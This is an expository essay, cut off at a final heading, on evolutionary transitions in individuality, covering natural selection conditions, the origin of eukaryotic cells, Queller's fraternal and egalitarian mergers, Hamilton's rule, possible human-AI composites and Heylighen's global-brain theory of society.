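# Human-machine symbiosis as an evolutionary transition in individuality

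## What is an evolutionary individual, and how does a new one arise?

Several times in the history of life, organisms that once lived and reproduced on their own have merged into a larger organism that reproduces as one. Single cells joined to form the first animals and plants. Long before that, two microbes merged to produce the complex cells that animals and plants are made of. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality, and some think humans may be going through one. In one version of this idea, people and the computers they rely on would become parts of a single new unit, as the two microbes did.

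In the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer equated human society with an organism, an idea that later fell largely into disrepute. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe a revival of the idea over the past two decades, though they call the field "largely speculative". Their survey opens a journal issue that includes Paul Rainey's proposal for a merger of humans with artificial intelligence. In the issue's closing paper, Dan McShea gives four reasons to doubt that any human transition has happened, is happening or will happen soon.

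Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an individual. In evolutionary biology, the word has a technical meaning based on natural selection.

### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). When all three conditions hold, the population evolves.

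The conditions require neither genes nor competition for scarce food. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring acquired their traits through culture. And if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. Selection can also act on things other than organisms. Lewontin's examples include RNA molecules that multiplied in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hindered copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant spread. An evolutionary individual is therefore any unit that varies, reproduces and passes its traits to offspring, so that natural selection acts on it as a whole.

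A beehive meets the conditions at several levels. Inside each bee, cell lines that divide faster leave more descendants in that body; Lewontin counted tumours as natural selection among cells. Bees also differ in how many offspring they leave. The queen lays most of the eggs, but workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Finally, colonies reproduce by swarming, in which a queen leaves with part of the workforce to found a new nest. Colonies differ in traits such as how much honey they store, and those that come through the winter well send out more swarms. New colonies tend to resemble the old because their queens come from the same family. This fits Lewontin's requirement that a reproducing group bud off new groups that share the property in question.

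Behaviour that benefits one bee may harm the hive. A worker's relatedness to another bee is roughly the fraction of her genes that the other bee can be expected to carry. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives this as 0.5 for her own son and 0.25 for her brother, the queen's son. Selection among bees therefore favours workers that lay eggs, although a colony in which every worker did so would neglect its brood. Honeybee workers police one another by destroying other workers' eggs, so efficiently that laying no longer benefits a worker. Policing has a genetic benefit because the queen mates with several males. Most workers are therefore half-sisters, and by the same calculation a worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is only 0.125, half her relatedness to a brother.

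Lewontin thought that selection among groups would usually lose such contests. He started from a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher, on which the average fitness of a population, W̄, rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members:

dW̄/dt = Var(W)

The theorem fails in several situations, such as when a type's success depends on how common it is, but Lewontin kept its qualitative lesson that selection can work only as fast as units with heritable differences are born and die. Groups turn over slowly, and immigrants reduce the differences between them.

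The exceptions are cases where groups die often. When Australia introduced the myxoma virus to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of the animals it infected. Later strains were milder. Each infected rabbit carries its own population of virus, and mosquitoes spread the virus only from live rabbits, so a population that kills its host quickly dies with it. Selection acted on whole populations of virus particles, even though these populations had no division of labour or other organisation that would lead anyone to call them organisms.

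### How two cells became one

Lewontin assumed that levels such as cells, organisms and colonies already exist for selection to act on. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, points out that the earliest life had no such nested structure, so the levels themselves need an evolutionary explanation. A transition in individuality is the process by which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new evolutionary individual. According to La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, a theory of this process has to explain how heritable differences in fitness, which at first exist only among the members, come to exist at the level of the group. The origin of organs such as hearts and livers is not a transition of this kind, because organs never lived independently and arose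 when cells already inside a body specialised.

The standard example of a new evolutionary individual is the eukaryotic cell, which arose from a merger of two simpler cells. Bacteria and archaea are two ancient groups of mostly small, simple cells. Eukaryotic cells, which make up animals, plants and fungi, have a nucleus, internal membranes and mitochondria, which convert energy for the rest of the cell. The host in the merger was probably an archaeon from the Asgard group, first discovered in deep-sea sediment in 2015. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) describes the group as the closest known relatives of eukaryotes. The partner was an alphaproteobacterium, whose descendants are mitochondria.

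Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated the timing with a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences between lineages into dates and is calibrated with fossils. The host's lineage split from the other known archaea between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago, and the partner's lineage split from the other known alphaproteobacteria between 2.37 and 2.13 billion years ago. The two were probably living together by about 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

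No living organism preserves the steps in between, so biologists reconstruct them. The association may have begun as an exchange of nutrients between neighbours, which Kay and colleagues find compatible with their results. At that stage each cell could still divide without the other, and a daughter of the host might end up without a partner. Later the bacterium lived inside the host, and genes of bacterial origin took on functions elsewhere in the cell, including in the nucleus. Some genes for the machinery that brings proteins into the mitochondrion duplicated early, between about 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago. A bacterium that imports proteins from its host has begun to lose its independence. Today mitochondria cannot reproduce without the rest of the cell, and daughter cells inherit them when the cell divides. The two partners now reproduce as one in the sense that a change in either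 spreads mainly by affecting how many daughter cells the pair leaves.

Biologists disagree about whether the merger caused the eukaryotic cell's complexity or came after most of it had evolved. Kay and colleagues found that 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin predated the merger, and they conclude that the host already had a nucleus and an elaborate internal skeleton. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, trace most of the conserved eukaryotic systems to the archaeal side and give the alphaproteobacterium a limited share, mainly in energy conversion. But they also note in the journal version that no known eukaryotic lineage has lacked mitochondria from the start, which lends some support to the view that the merger set off the cell's reorganisation.

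Neither piece of evidence is decisive. Lineages without mitochondria may have existed and died out. Kay and colleagues were limited to 135 gene trees that suited their method, and the date of a duplication gives only a maximum age for the copied gene's current function. On both accounts, though, two lineages that had been separate for a very long time became one.

### Two meanings of "major transition"

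The phrase "major transition" comes from a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who used it in two senses. In the individuality sense, units that could once replicate independently become able to replicate only as part of a larger whole, as happened with the complex cell. In the information sense, the way living things store and pass on information changes. Their list therefore included the shift from RNA to DNA and the origin of human language, neither of which created a new unit for selection to act on.

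Okasha would drop the information sense. He finds the idea of a "way" of transmitting information murky, and he thinks a general theory is more likely to succeed if the events it covers are really alike. Szathmáry has defended keeping both senses, arguing that they are linked in practice. A many-celled body needed a way for specialised cells, such as liver cells, to pass on their state when they divide, and insect colonies needed signals and social learning before they could function as units. Carmel and colleagues say that the two kinds of change often coincide, but not always.

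Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, accepts that rapid technological change is likely to change how people store and transmit information, but separates such changes from those that also produce a new, clearly defined unit of selection. Printing, for example, transformed what one generation could pass to the next, but readers went on having children and presses went on producing books for anyone who would buy them. A reader and a library never reproduced together as a unit. A technology can therefore transform the culture of everyone on Earth while selection continues to act on the same units. If Szathmáry is right that changes in information transmission and transitions in individuality are linked, a change of this kind might still help to prepare such a transition, but it would be poor evidence that one had happened.

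### From a cooperative group to an integrated whole

West and colleagues use "transition" only in the individuality sense, and they divide it into two steps. First, organisms form a cooperative group, and then the group turns into an integrated whole. For a group to form, cooperation has to bring some benefit, such as defence against predators, and that benefit has to go to those who cooperate or to their kin. Otherwise cheats, who take the benefit without cooperating, will do better.

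Integration involves division of labour, signals that coordinate the members, and eventually the loss of abilities needed to live alone. Division of labour is advantageous when a member that doubles its effort on one task more than doubles the result, or when two tasks interfere with each other. Some cyanobacteria split photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation between cells because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Members of one species usually have to form a group before they can specialise, while partners from different species may already have different abilities when they join.

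West and colleagues then apply two tests to the resulting group. Mutual dependence means the members can no longer replicate if the group breaks up. Negligible conflict means they have so little to gain at one another's expense that biologists can treat the group as a single organism pursuing its own reproduction. They judge some familiar cases as follows.

| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
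|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Slime moulds that gather into a fruiting body | No | No |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No |

Dependence is relative to a particular group. A male lion needs zebras to eat, and the zebras need grass, but that does not make lion, zebra and grass one individual. The test for the lion is whether his cells can replicate apart from one another. Whether conflict is negligible is also a matter of judgement, and the answer can vary by trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony forages as a unit, but the queen and workers are in open conflict over how many males and females to raise.

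In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) reject the emphasis on conflict. They argue that a transition in social insects is complete when a colony has permanently distinct queens and workers and cannot go back, and that reaching this point did not require reduced conflict. The difference matters for the stingless bee *Melipona*. West and colleagues deny that it has made the transition because 5 to 14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens, but it belongs to the corbiculate bees, a group in which Boomsma and Gawne recognise such transitions.

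Cooperation does not automatically lead to integration. The biologist Stephen Stearns has suggested that humans may have stalled partway through a transition, but Okasha warns against this view. Multicellular life has evolved at least sixteen times, yet the great majority of bacterial and archaeal lineages have never merged into anything larger. A moderate level of cooperation may itself be stable. West and colleagues concede that biologists understand cooperation far better than integration, and that no formal theory yet explains how conflict disappears between partners of different species.

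### Vertical and horizontal transmission

The best clue to whether partners of different species form an evolutionary individual is how they get from one generation to the next. In vertical transmission, parents pass the partner to their offspring, as aphids do with the bacterium *Buchnera*. In horizontal transmission, the partner spreads between unrelated hosts, either directly or through their surroundings.

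The route of transmission matters first because it affects conflict between bacteria and their host. If all the bacteria in a host are genetically identical and can reach new hosts only through its offspring, they can spread only by helping it reproduce. Bacteria that can move to an unrelated host may do well even if they harm their current one. West and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner was associated with the loss of horizontal transmission. Hosts that acquire new partners each generation tend to rely on sanctions. Legumes feed cooperative root bacteria better than uncooperative ones, and some squid eliminate bacteria that fail to produce light. Sanctions can maintain a partnership, but West and colleagues doubt that they suppress competition enough for a transition.

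The transmission route also determines whether the combination of partners is heritable. If a squid does unusually well with one strain of bacteria but its young collect their own bacteria from the sea, the successful pairing ends with the parent, and selection cannot act on it across generations. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) makes the more general point that vertical transmission synchronises what the partners pass on, so that differences between whole partnerships can persist and selection can act on them.

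### Integrated systems and superorganisms

However well its parts cooperate, a thing is not an evolutionary individual unless it has offspring that resemble it. A car is integrated, in that its parts work together and it stops if the fuel pump fails, but cars do not reproduce. The virus populations in Australian rabbits were the reverse case, since selection acted on them as groups though they were hardly integrated.

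"Superorganism", the word that writers on human society use most often, means a group of organisms integrated closely enough to be described as one organism. According to Boomsma and Gawne, Spencer used it for human societies, and William Morton Wheeler gave it a stricter sense in the early twentieth century, when he applied it to insect colonies whose members belong to physically distinct castes. Later authors broadened it again to cover many kinds of harmonious group. In this loose sense, the word applies whether or not the group has offspring, so a society could be a superorganism without being a unit of selection.

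The biologist David Queller argues that if a honeybee colony is organised enough to be called a superorganism, biologists should simply call it an organism. Okasha agrees, but notes that the bees in such a colony would then not be organisms, just as most biologists would say that an animal's cells are not. Few people will accept that. Okasha thinks one defensible solution is to treat being an organism as a matter of degree. A honeybee colony and its bees would then both be partly organisms, and might stay that way indefinitely.

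## How do mergers of like and unlike units differ?

A honeybee colony and a eukaryotic cell both arose through a transition in individuality, but from very different parts. The bees in a colony are a mother and her offspring, and almost none of the daughters reproduce. The cell combines two unrelated lineages, which both go on multiplying inside it. The biologist David Queller distinguished these two kinds of merger in 1997, in a review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, and looked more closely at mergers of relatives in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* (2000). He called mergers of relatives "fraternal" and mergers of unlike units "egalitarian", after the French Revolution's "liberté, égalité, fraternité". According to Herron, in *David Queller on individuality*, liberty stands for organisms that live on their own.

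A fraternal transition is a merger of like, related units, some of which may give up reproduction. The cells of an animal's body all descend from one fertilised egg, but only eggs and sperm can start a new animal. An egalitarian transition is a merger of unlike, unrelated units that each keep reproducing, as the archaeon and bacterium that formed the first eukaryotic cell did. "Egalitarian" refers only to reproduction and does not imply equal power. Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterial partner lost most of its genome.

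### Queller's comparison

Queller contrasted the two kinds of merger in a table, which Smit adapts in *The Social Evolution of Human Nature* as follows.

| | Egalitarian | Fraternal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Different molecules in one compartment; genes in chromosomes; nucleus and organelles in a cell; individuals in sexual unions | Molecules of one kind in a compartment; organelles of one kind in a cell; cells in a body; individuals in a colony |
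| Units | Unlike, not interchangeable | Like, interchangeable |
| Reproductive division of labour | No | Yes |
| What keeps conflict in check | Fairness in reproduction; each partner's need for the other | Kinship |
| First benefit of merging | Partners with different abilities share out the work | Savings that come with size; specialisation follows later |
| How complexity grows | Symbiosis | Epigenesis |
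| Greatest hurdle | Keeping conflict in check | Finding a first benefit |

When like units such as identical cells join, neither gains a new ability, so the benefit has to come from numbers. Smit thinks that the first benefit was probably greater size, and that specialised cells evolved later, once multicellular organisms were competing with other organisms. When unlike units join, one can supply something new from the start, as a bacterium living inside a host can. The difficulty is keeping either partner from multiplying at the other's expense.

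The two kinds of merger also become more complex in different ways. In epigenesis, cells with the same genes develop differently because different genes are active in them, which is how one fertilised egg produces both liver and nerve cells. In symbiosis, a new partner brings its own genes, as when the ancestors of plants acquired chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that the two kinds of merger require different traits to evolve. Fraternal mergers depend on traits that control who mixes with whom, such as the number of cells that found a new group. Egalitarian mergers depend on a way for separate lineages to disperse together, such as a change from horizontal to vertical transmission.

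### Hamilton's rule

The table's entry on reproductive division of labour needs explaining, because a trait that stops its bearer from reproducing ought to disappear. The biologist W. D. Hamilton offered a solution in 1964. A gene that makes a bee help others can spread through the relatives she helps, since they may carry copies of it. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, a set of lecture slides, states the condition with two values of relatedness:

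b × r(beneficiaries) > c × r(own offspring)

Here b is the benefit, the number of extra young that survive because of the help. The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper forgoes. Each number is multiplied by the helper's relatedness to the young counted.

Suppose a helper gives up one offspring and three extra young survive as a result, so b = 3 and c = 1.

| The extra young are | Benefit side | Cost side | Can helping spread? |
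|---|---|---|---|
| Clones of the helper | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Full siblings of the helper | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Offspring of an unrelated partner | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | No |

If the helper reproduces by dividing, the cost in the last row rises to 1 and the answer stays the same. Raising the benefit from 3 to 300 would not change the answer either, because the relatedness is zero. A unit that became sterile to help an unrelated partner would leave no copies of the gene responsible, either through its own offspring or through its partner's.

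For clones and full siblings, relatedness to the beneficiaries equals relatedness to the helper's own offspring, so the two values cancel and helping can spread whenever b is greater than c. For full siblings, this requires the extra young to be the helper's siblings, not a sibling's offspring. A helper's relatedness to a full sister's offspring is only 0.25, so helping a sister to breed can spread only if b is more than twice c. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives the more familiar form of the rule, rb − c > 0, which has the same result when r is relatedness to the sister herself. With the numbers above, 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the condition is met.

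### How relatives come to give up reproduction

A steady supply of full siblings requires parents who mate only with each other. Bourke (2019) explains in *Inclusive fitness and the major transitions in evolution* that if a queen mates with one male for life, a potential worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Even the slightest gain in efficiency then favours helping. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only under such strict monogamy, in ants, termites and certain bees and wasps. Honeybee queens now mate with several males, but in Boomsma's account, summarised by Bourke (2023) in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, such departures from monogamy came after workers had irreversibly committed to helping.

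Another explanation for sterile workers is based on how sex is determined in bees, wasps and ants. Males come from unfertilised eggs, so they have only one set of genes and pass all of it to each daughter. This raises the relatedness between full sisters to 0.75, compared with 0.5 between mother and daughter. But a worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25. Queller points out that if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5, the same as for her own young. Selection then favours helping only if it lets relatives produce more additional offspring than the helper gives up, as is also true among cells.

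The cells of a body that grows from a single cell have a relatedness of 1, apart from new mutations. Smit cites evidence that obligate multicellularity, in which cells can replicate only as part of the organism, has evolved only in groups with this relatedness. Slime moulds, whose fruiting bodies may mix different clones, have not become obligate groups.

Queller's slides also examine whether a selfish mutation could break up a clone. Suppose a mutant cell pushes its way into the tissue that produces eggs or spores. It gains extra descendants by displacing other cells in that body, but only once, because each descendant grows into an organism made entirely of mutant cells, with no other cells to exploit. The damage to the organism recurs in every generation. Such mutations do badly unless they arise often and act late in development. Mutations that make cells divide faster are more dangerous,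 because their advantage builds up with every division.

Clones and full siblings have the same threshold in Hamilton's rule, but conflict is more likely in families. Bourke (2023) argues that there was no conflict at the origin of multicellularity, whereas early insect colonies faced conflict over replacing the founding queen. Relatedness may explain the difference. A cell in a clone is as closely related to the offspring of any other cell as to its own. In a family where both sexes have two parents, a daughter who replaces her mother as breeder has a relatedness of 0.5 to the new brood, as she did to the old one. Her full sisters' relatedness to the brood falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because they now raise nieces and nephews. The daughter therefore gains if she produces slightly more young than her mother, but her sisters gain only if she produces more than twice as many.

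High relatedness allows sterile helpers to evolve but doesn't guarantee that they will. Volvocine algae all grow as clones, yet some consist of identical cells while others have separate body and reproductive cells. Bumblebee and honeybee workers never mate, but up to 45% of bumblebee workers lay unfertilised eggs, compared with 0.01% of honeybee workers (Bourke, 2019). Bourke suggests that larger groups tend to evolve a sharper division between breeders and helpers, though he thinks the idea needs more study, especially for multicellular organisms.

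Large colonies pose another difficulty, because one more worker among thousands may add very little, which makes the benefit in Hamilton's rule small. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* treats this extreme redundancy as a puzzle for explanations based on relatedness, and proposes coercion as the main solution. Honeybees, for example, use a form of coercion when they police eggs laid by workers.

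Biologists also still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. The example above keeps benefit and cost fixed, but in many groups the value of one member's help depends on what the others do. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives a set of nested rules for the different ways fitness can depend on social behaviour. Bourke (2019) defends the simpler rule as a sound approximation when each evolutionary step is small. On either view, a gene for complete sterility cannot spread by helping only those who carry no copies of it.

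### Why unlike partners keep reproducing

Queller's table describes the partners in an egalitarian merger as non-fungible, meaning that neither can stand in for the other. Each performs functions that the other lacks, and at first can pass them on only by reproducing itself. A worker bee can be sterile because her mother carries the genes for making workers and will produce more. But a nucleus cannot build a mitochondrion, because new mitochondria come only from the division of existing ones. If mitochondria stopped reproducing, later generations of cells would have none.

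This protection can weaken when a gene moves from the bacterial partner to the nucleus. The nucleus then transmits the gene, so one of the partner's contributions no longer depends on the partner's reproduction.

Smit concludes that egalitarian mergers involve mutual benefit but no altruism. But *Principles of cooperation across systems* notes that r in Hamilton's rule can measure any tendency of cooperators to interact with one another, even between species. On that reading, r could be above zero for partners with no common ancestry, and costly help between them might spread if those who give help usually receive it. Even this wider reading does not explain a completely sterile partner, because help in return cannot increase the reproduction of a unit that does not reproduce. A bacterium could evolve to sacrifice itself for members of its clone in the same host, but kinship among the bacteria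 would explain the sacrifice, and the host would benefit only incidentally.

Partners of unlike kinds lack kinship, so they need some other check on competition. In *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, Frank (2003) identifies kin selection and the repression of competition as the two main forces behind cooperation. When members of a group have few opportunities to compete with their neighbours, they can do better only by making the group more productive.

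Reproduction is fair, in one sense, when no partner can get ahead separately from the whole, as in sexual reproduction. An animal's chromosomes come in pairs, and each member of a pair normally has an equal chance of entering a given egg or sperm. A gene on one of them can therefore usually spread only by improving the animal's success. Some genes do raise their own chance of being passed on, and Bourke (2023) counts the conflict over such genes among those that earlier transitions had to resolve before multicellular life could begin. Mitochondria pass to offspring through the egg, so a mutation in them spreads only if the mother reproduces well, and a male that carries it does not pass it on.

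### One merger can be of both kinds

Mitochondria appear on both sides of Queller's table. They are egalitarian partners of the nucleus but fraternal to one another, because the mitochondria within a cell are organelles of one kind. If one fails, others can replace it because they do the same work and carry nearly the same genes, but a nucleus could not replace them all. A kind of part can therefore be essential even though each part of that kind is replaceable.

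"Fraternal" and "egalitarian" describe relations between particular parts, so a larger individual may contain both kinds of merger. For example, a honeybee colony is a fraternal merger of bees, and each bee's cells are the result of an egalitarian merger.

### Humans, machines and copies of a model

A composite here means one or more humans together with the AI system coupled to them. Whether it would be a merger of like or unlike units depends on which of its parts are compared.

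In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey classes a merger between humans and machines as egalitarian because the partners are unlike and unrelated. Since their relatedness is zero, Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect either partner to evolve sterility to benefit the other.

A person and a present-day AI system are different and unrelated, like the partners in an egalitarian merger, but the definition of such a merger also requires both partners to reproduce. In his 2026 paper, Rainey describes present AI systems as persisting and receiving updates without reproducing independently. He adds that Queller's categories assume partners that were already separate individuals, whereas humans made AI. He proposes the term "autogenic" for a merger in which a lineage produces the new part itself.

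A merger of humans with one another would fit neither column of the table well. Humans are units of the same kind, as in a fraternal merger, but their relatedness outside the family is low. With the figures used earlier, a gene that led someone to forgo a child so that strangers could raise three more would gain 0 and lose 0.5. Full siblings and their parents have the relatedness that insect colonies started from, but people usually have children with partners from outside the family. In Boomsma's framework, a group that takes in new genes this way is an "open" society, and transitions never begin from open societies. Rainey thinks a fraternal merger of humans is improbable for a related reason, which is that human groups are genetically mixed and individuals would gain by defecting from norms that disadvantage them. Smit predicts that human societies will never become groups whose members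 cannot reproduce outside them.

Copies of one AI model resemble clones, though this is an inference from Queller's criteria. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and exact copies have identical weights. They are like units because one copy can replace another doing the same task. If such copies reproduced and varied, Hamilton's rule would apply to them much as it applies to the cells of a body. Some copies could then do all the work and leave no successors while others were the source of new copies, with little evolutionary conflict between the two groups.

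The resemblance has limits. People and companies decide how many copies to make, so the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule, which count offspring, have no obvious values for a copy. Copies also stop being identical when different users retrain them, and they may act differently if they store different information about their users. Identical copies do not necessarily cooperate either. Hamilton's rule concerns the traits that selection favours over generations, and two copies with the same weights can still work against each other if their users give them opposing tasks.

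## Is networked society a superorganism with a global brain?

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, has argued since the 1990s that humanity and its technology are turning into a single organism, with the computer network as its nervous system. He calls this nervous system the global brain. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* quotes Heylighen and Lenartowicz's 2016 definition of the global brain as the adaptive network that all the people on the planet form with the technologies connecting them.

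Heylighen's most detailed account, *The Global Superorganism* (2007), argues that treating society as if it were an organism helps to explain how it is changing. He writes that whether society is a superorganism "in the strict sense" is not really the issue. He also makes the bolder claim that global society already is a living system, and that it comes to resemble an organism more closely as technology and globalisation advance.

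Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* divides the history of the idea into three traditions. Organicists such as Spencer regarded society as a living thing, though Spencer thought it had no counterpart to a brain. Encyclopedists wanted a common store of knowledge. In 1935 the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined people consulting it from their armchairs on individual screens, and soon afterwards H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he called a world brain. Emergentists expected a higher level of consciousness to emerge. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a worldwide network of thought, and the physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain". Heylighen faults the organicists for ignoring conflict and the emergentists for assuming that more communication would be enough. He draws most on the computer scientist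 Valentin Turchin, who predicted in 1977 that people would connect their nervous systems directly and form a global "superbeing".

### Society's metabolism and nervous system

Heylighen starts from a list of functions that the systems theorist James Grier Miller thought every living system, from a cell to a society, performs. Some of these functions process matter and energy, and others process information.

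| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in matter and energy | Eating, drinking, inhaling | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
| Converting them | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing the products | Circulation of the blood | Transport networks |
| Removing waste | Urine, faeces, exhaled air | Sewers, waste disposal, smokestacks |
| Sensing | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers |
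| Carrying signals | Nerves | Communication media |
| Learning associations | Changes in synapses | Scientific discovery, social learning |
| Storing what has been learned | Neural memory | Libraries, schools |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |
| Carrying out decisions | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives |

The police and the army play the part of an immune system. A function does not need its own organ, and several institutions may share the same function.

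The comparison is a useful description but weak evidence that society is an organism. Miller also applied his list to organs and communities, neither of which Heylighen counts as an organism. A large hospital would also fill most of the rows, since it takes in supplies, moves them around, removes waste, keeps records and makes decisions.

Heylighen also uses William Powers's model of behaviour to explain how the functions work together without anyone in charge. Powers described behaviour as a loop in which an organism perceives a situation, compares it with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. A mammal that is too cold, for example, shivers until its temperature recovers. Heylighen thinks markets work the same way. If bread is scarce, its price rises, bakers produce more and the shortage shrinks. The price acts as the signal and the goal comes from what consumers collectively want, so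 in this model people supply the superorganism's goals as well as doing its work.

### A system that produces its own parts

Heylighen separates organisms from other organised things using the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes its own components. A cell, for example, makes its own molecules, which carry out the processes that make more of them. Heylighen counts people and artefacts, such as buildings, roads and computers, as the physical components of society. People use existing artefacts to help produce other people and new artefacts.

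The definition of autopoiesis requires closure, meaning that every component must be produced by other components of the same system, although raw materials and energy may enter from outside. A country fails this test because it imports machines, knowledge and people, and companies and families fail it too. Heylighen concludes that only global society as a whole is properly autopoietic.

Maturana and Varela would restrict the term "autopoiesis" to biological organisms, and their definition also requires a system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Heylighen replies that the Earth's atmosphere and crust give society a boundary. Similarly, a hermit crab is alive even though it lives in another animal's shell. Heylighen also allows for degrees of autopoiesis, since animals depend on plants for complex molecules and society depends on trees and fossil fuels.

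Closure is easier to achieve at the scale of the planet than Heylighen suggests, because all trade is internal once the system includes every country. The biosphere would pass the same test, since organisms produce one another's food and recycle one another's waste, yet few biologists would call it an organism on that ground alone. Autopoiesis is defined by self-maintenance, and the definition deliberately omits reproduction. Heylighen thinks a self-producing system can usually reproduce but doesn't have to, and points out that a childless aunt is still alive.

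### Less friction and more specialisation

Heylighen expects economic competition to make a self-maintaining society more integrated, although such a society might otherwise stay loosely organised for ever. Suppliers compete to provide more for less, so moving goods, people and information keeps getting cheaper. He calls this a reduction of friction.

Specialisation also reinforces itself. Someone who lives near fruit trees may find it easier to trade fruit for meat than to hunt. Each request for fruit gives them more practice, which leads to more requests. The specialist also comes to depend on others for everything else. Heylighen calls the growing specialisation differentiation and the growing dependence integration, and he expects each to drive the other.

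Lower friction changes organisations too. A hospital once employed its own cleaners because finding, instructing and checking an outside firm took too much effort. When communication is easy, it can hire a specialist firm that also cleans other hospitals. Heylighen expects companies doing the same work to merge, while those doing different work multiply and separate. Hierarchies should flatten, because the hospital only has to tell the cleaners which rooms to clean and to what standard, instead of commanding them.

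Friction also slows harmful processes, so removing it lets them spread. Diseases travel with passengers, computer viruses travel with data, and a wave of selling on a stock exchange can set off more selling. A poor harvest in one country may affect production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth. Heylighen compares this to the evolution of blood circulation, which carried both nutrients and microbes around the body faster. White blood cells then evolved to control the microbes. Society likewise needs to detect and correct more problems as its parts become more connected, which is how he explains the growth of global institutions and, above all, of the computer network.

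Heylighen made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. They included a computer immune system, a web that learns from its users, and automated tunnels that would carry goods to every home in densely populated cities. He expected most of these developments within 10 to 20 years of 2007, and wrote that if several failed to happen, that would be sufficient reason to abandon the model. That period is nearly over, and no city supplies all its homes through such tunnels. But even if every prediction had come true, this would have been limited evidence for a superorganism. Heylighen concedes that a weaker theory of globalisation could probably explain most of the trends he describes, although he thinks it would not have led to such specific predictions.

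### Turchin's metasystem transition

Heylighen calls the growth of this integrated whole a metasystem transition, Turchin's term for the appearance of a new level of control over previously separate systems. Turchin also applied the term to the evolution of the nervous system. In the simplest arrangement, each sensor is wired to one muscle or other effector, so a given stimulus always produces the same response. A further level connects these pathways according to a fixed programme, which produces complex reflexes. Learning adds a way to change the connections, and thinking adds a way to work through situations the animal is not currently experiencing.

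Heylighen applies the concept to society in two ways, first to people and then to the network that connects them. In his view, people's growing specialisation and dependence on one another bind them into a larger system, as cells once joined to form animals. *Towards a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 1997) describes how the network developed in stages. The telegraph and telephone came first and connect one person to another, radio and television connect one to many, and computer networks connect many to many. Heylighen expected the network to become able to learn next, and then to think.

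Neither use of the term establishes a transition in individuality. A lineage of animals that evolves the ability to learn gains a new level of control but no new unit of selection. A global network could likewise go through every stage in Heylighen's sequence without creating a new unit of selection.

The analogy with cells has another difficulty. An animal's cells are usually clones, but people are mostly unrelated, so something other than kinship has to stop free riders. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, examined how far Turchin's concept applies to social systems given such obstacles. As Heylighen later summarised their proposed solution, people tend to adopt the beliefs and rules of the majority around them. A free rider is usually in a minority of one and comes under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then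 do better than other groups, so those rules spread.

Heylighen also draws on the evolutionist John Stewart, who proposed that even selfish rulers may protect cooperation. A warlord who seizes a community to exploit it may suppress cheating because he needs the community to prosper if he is to withstand rival warlords. Both explanations rely on competition between groups.

### A web that learns from its users

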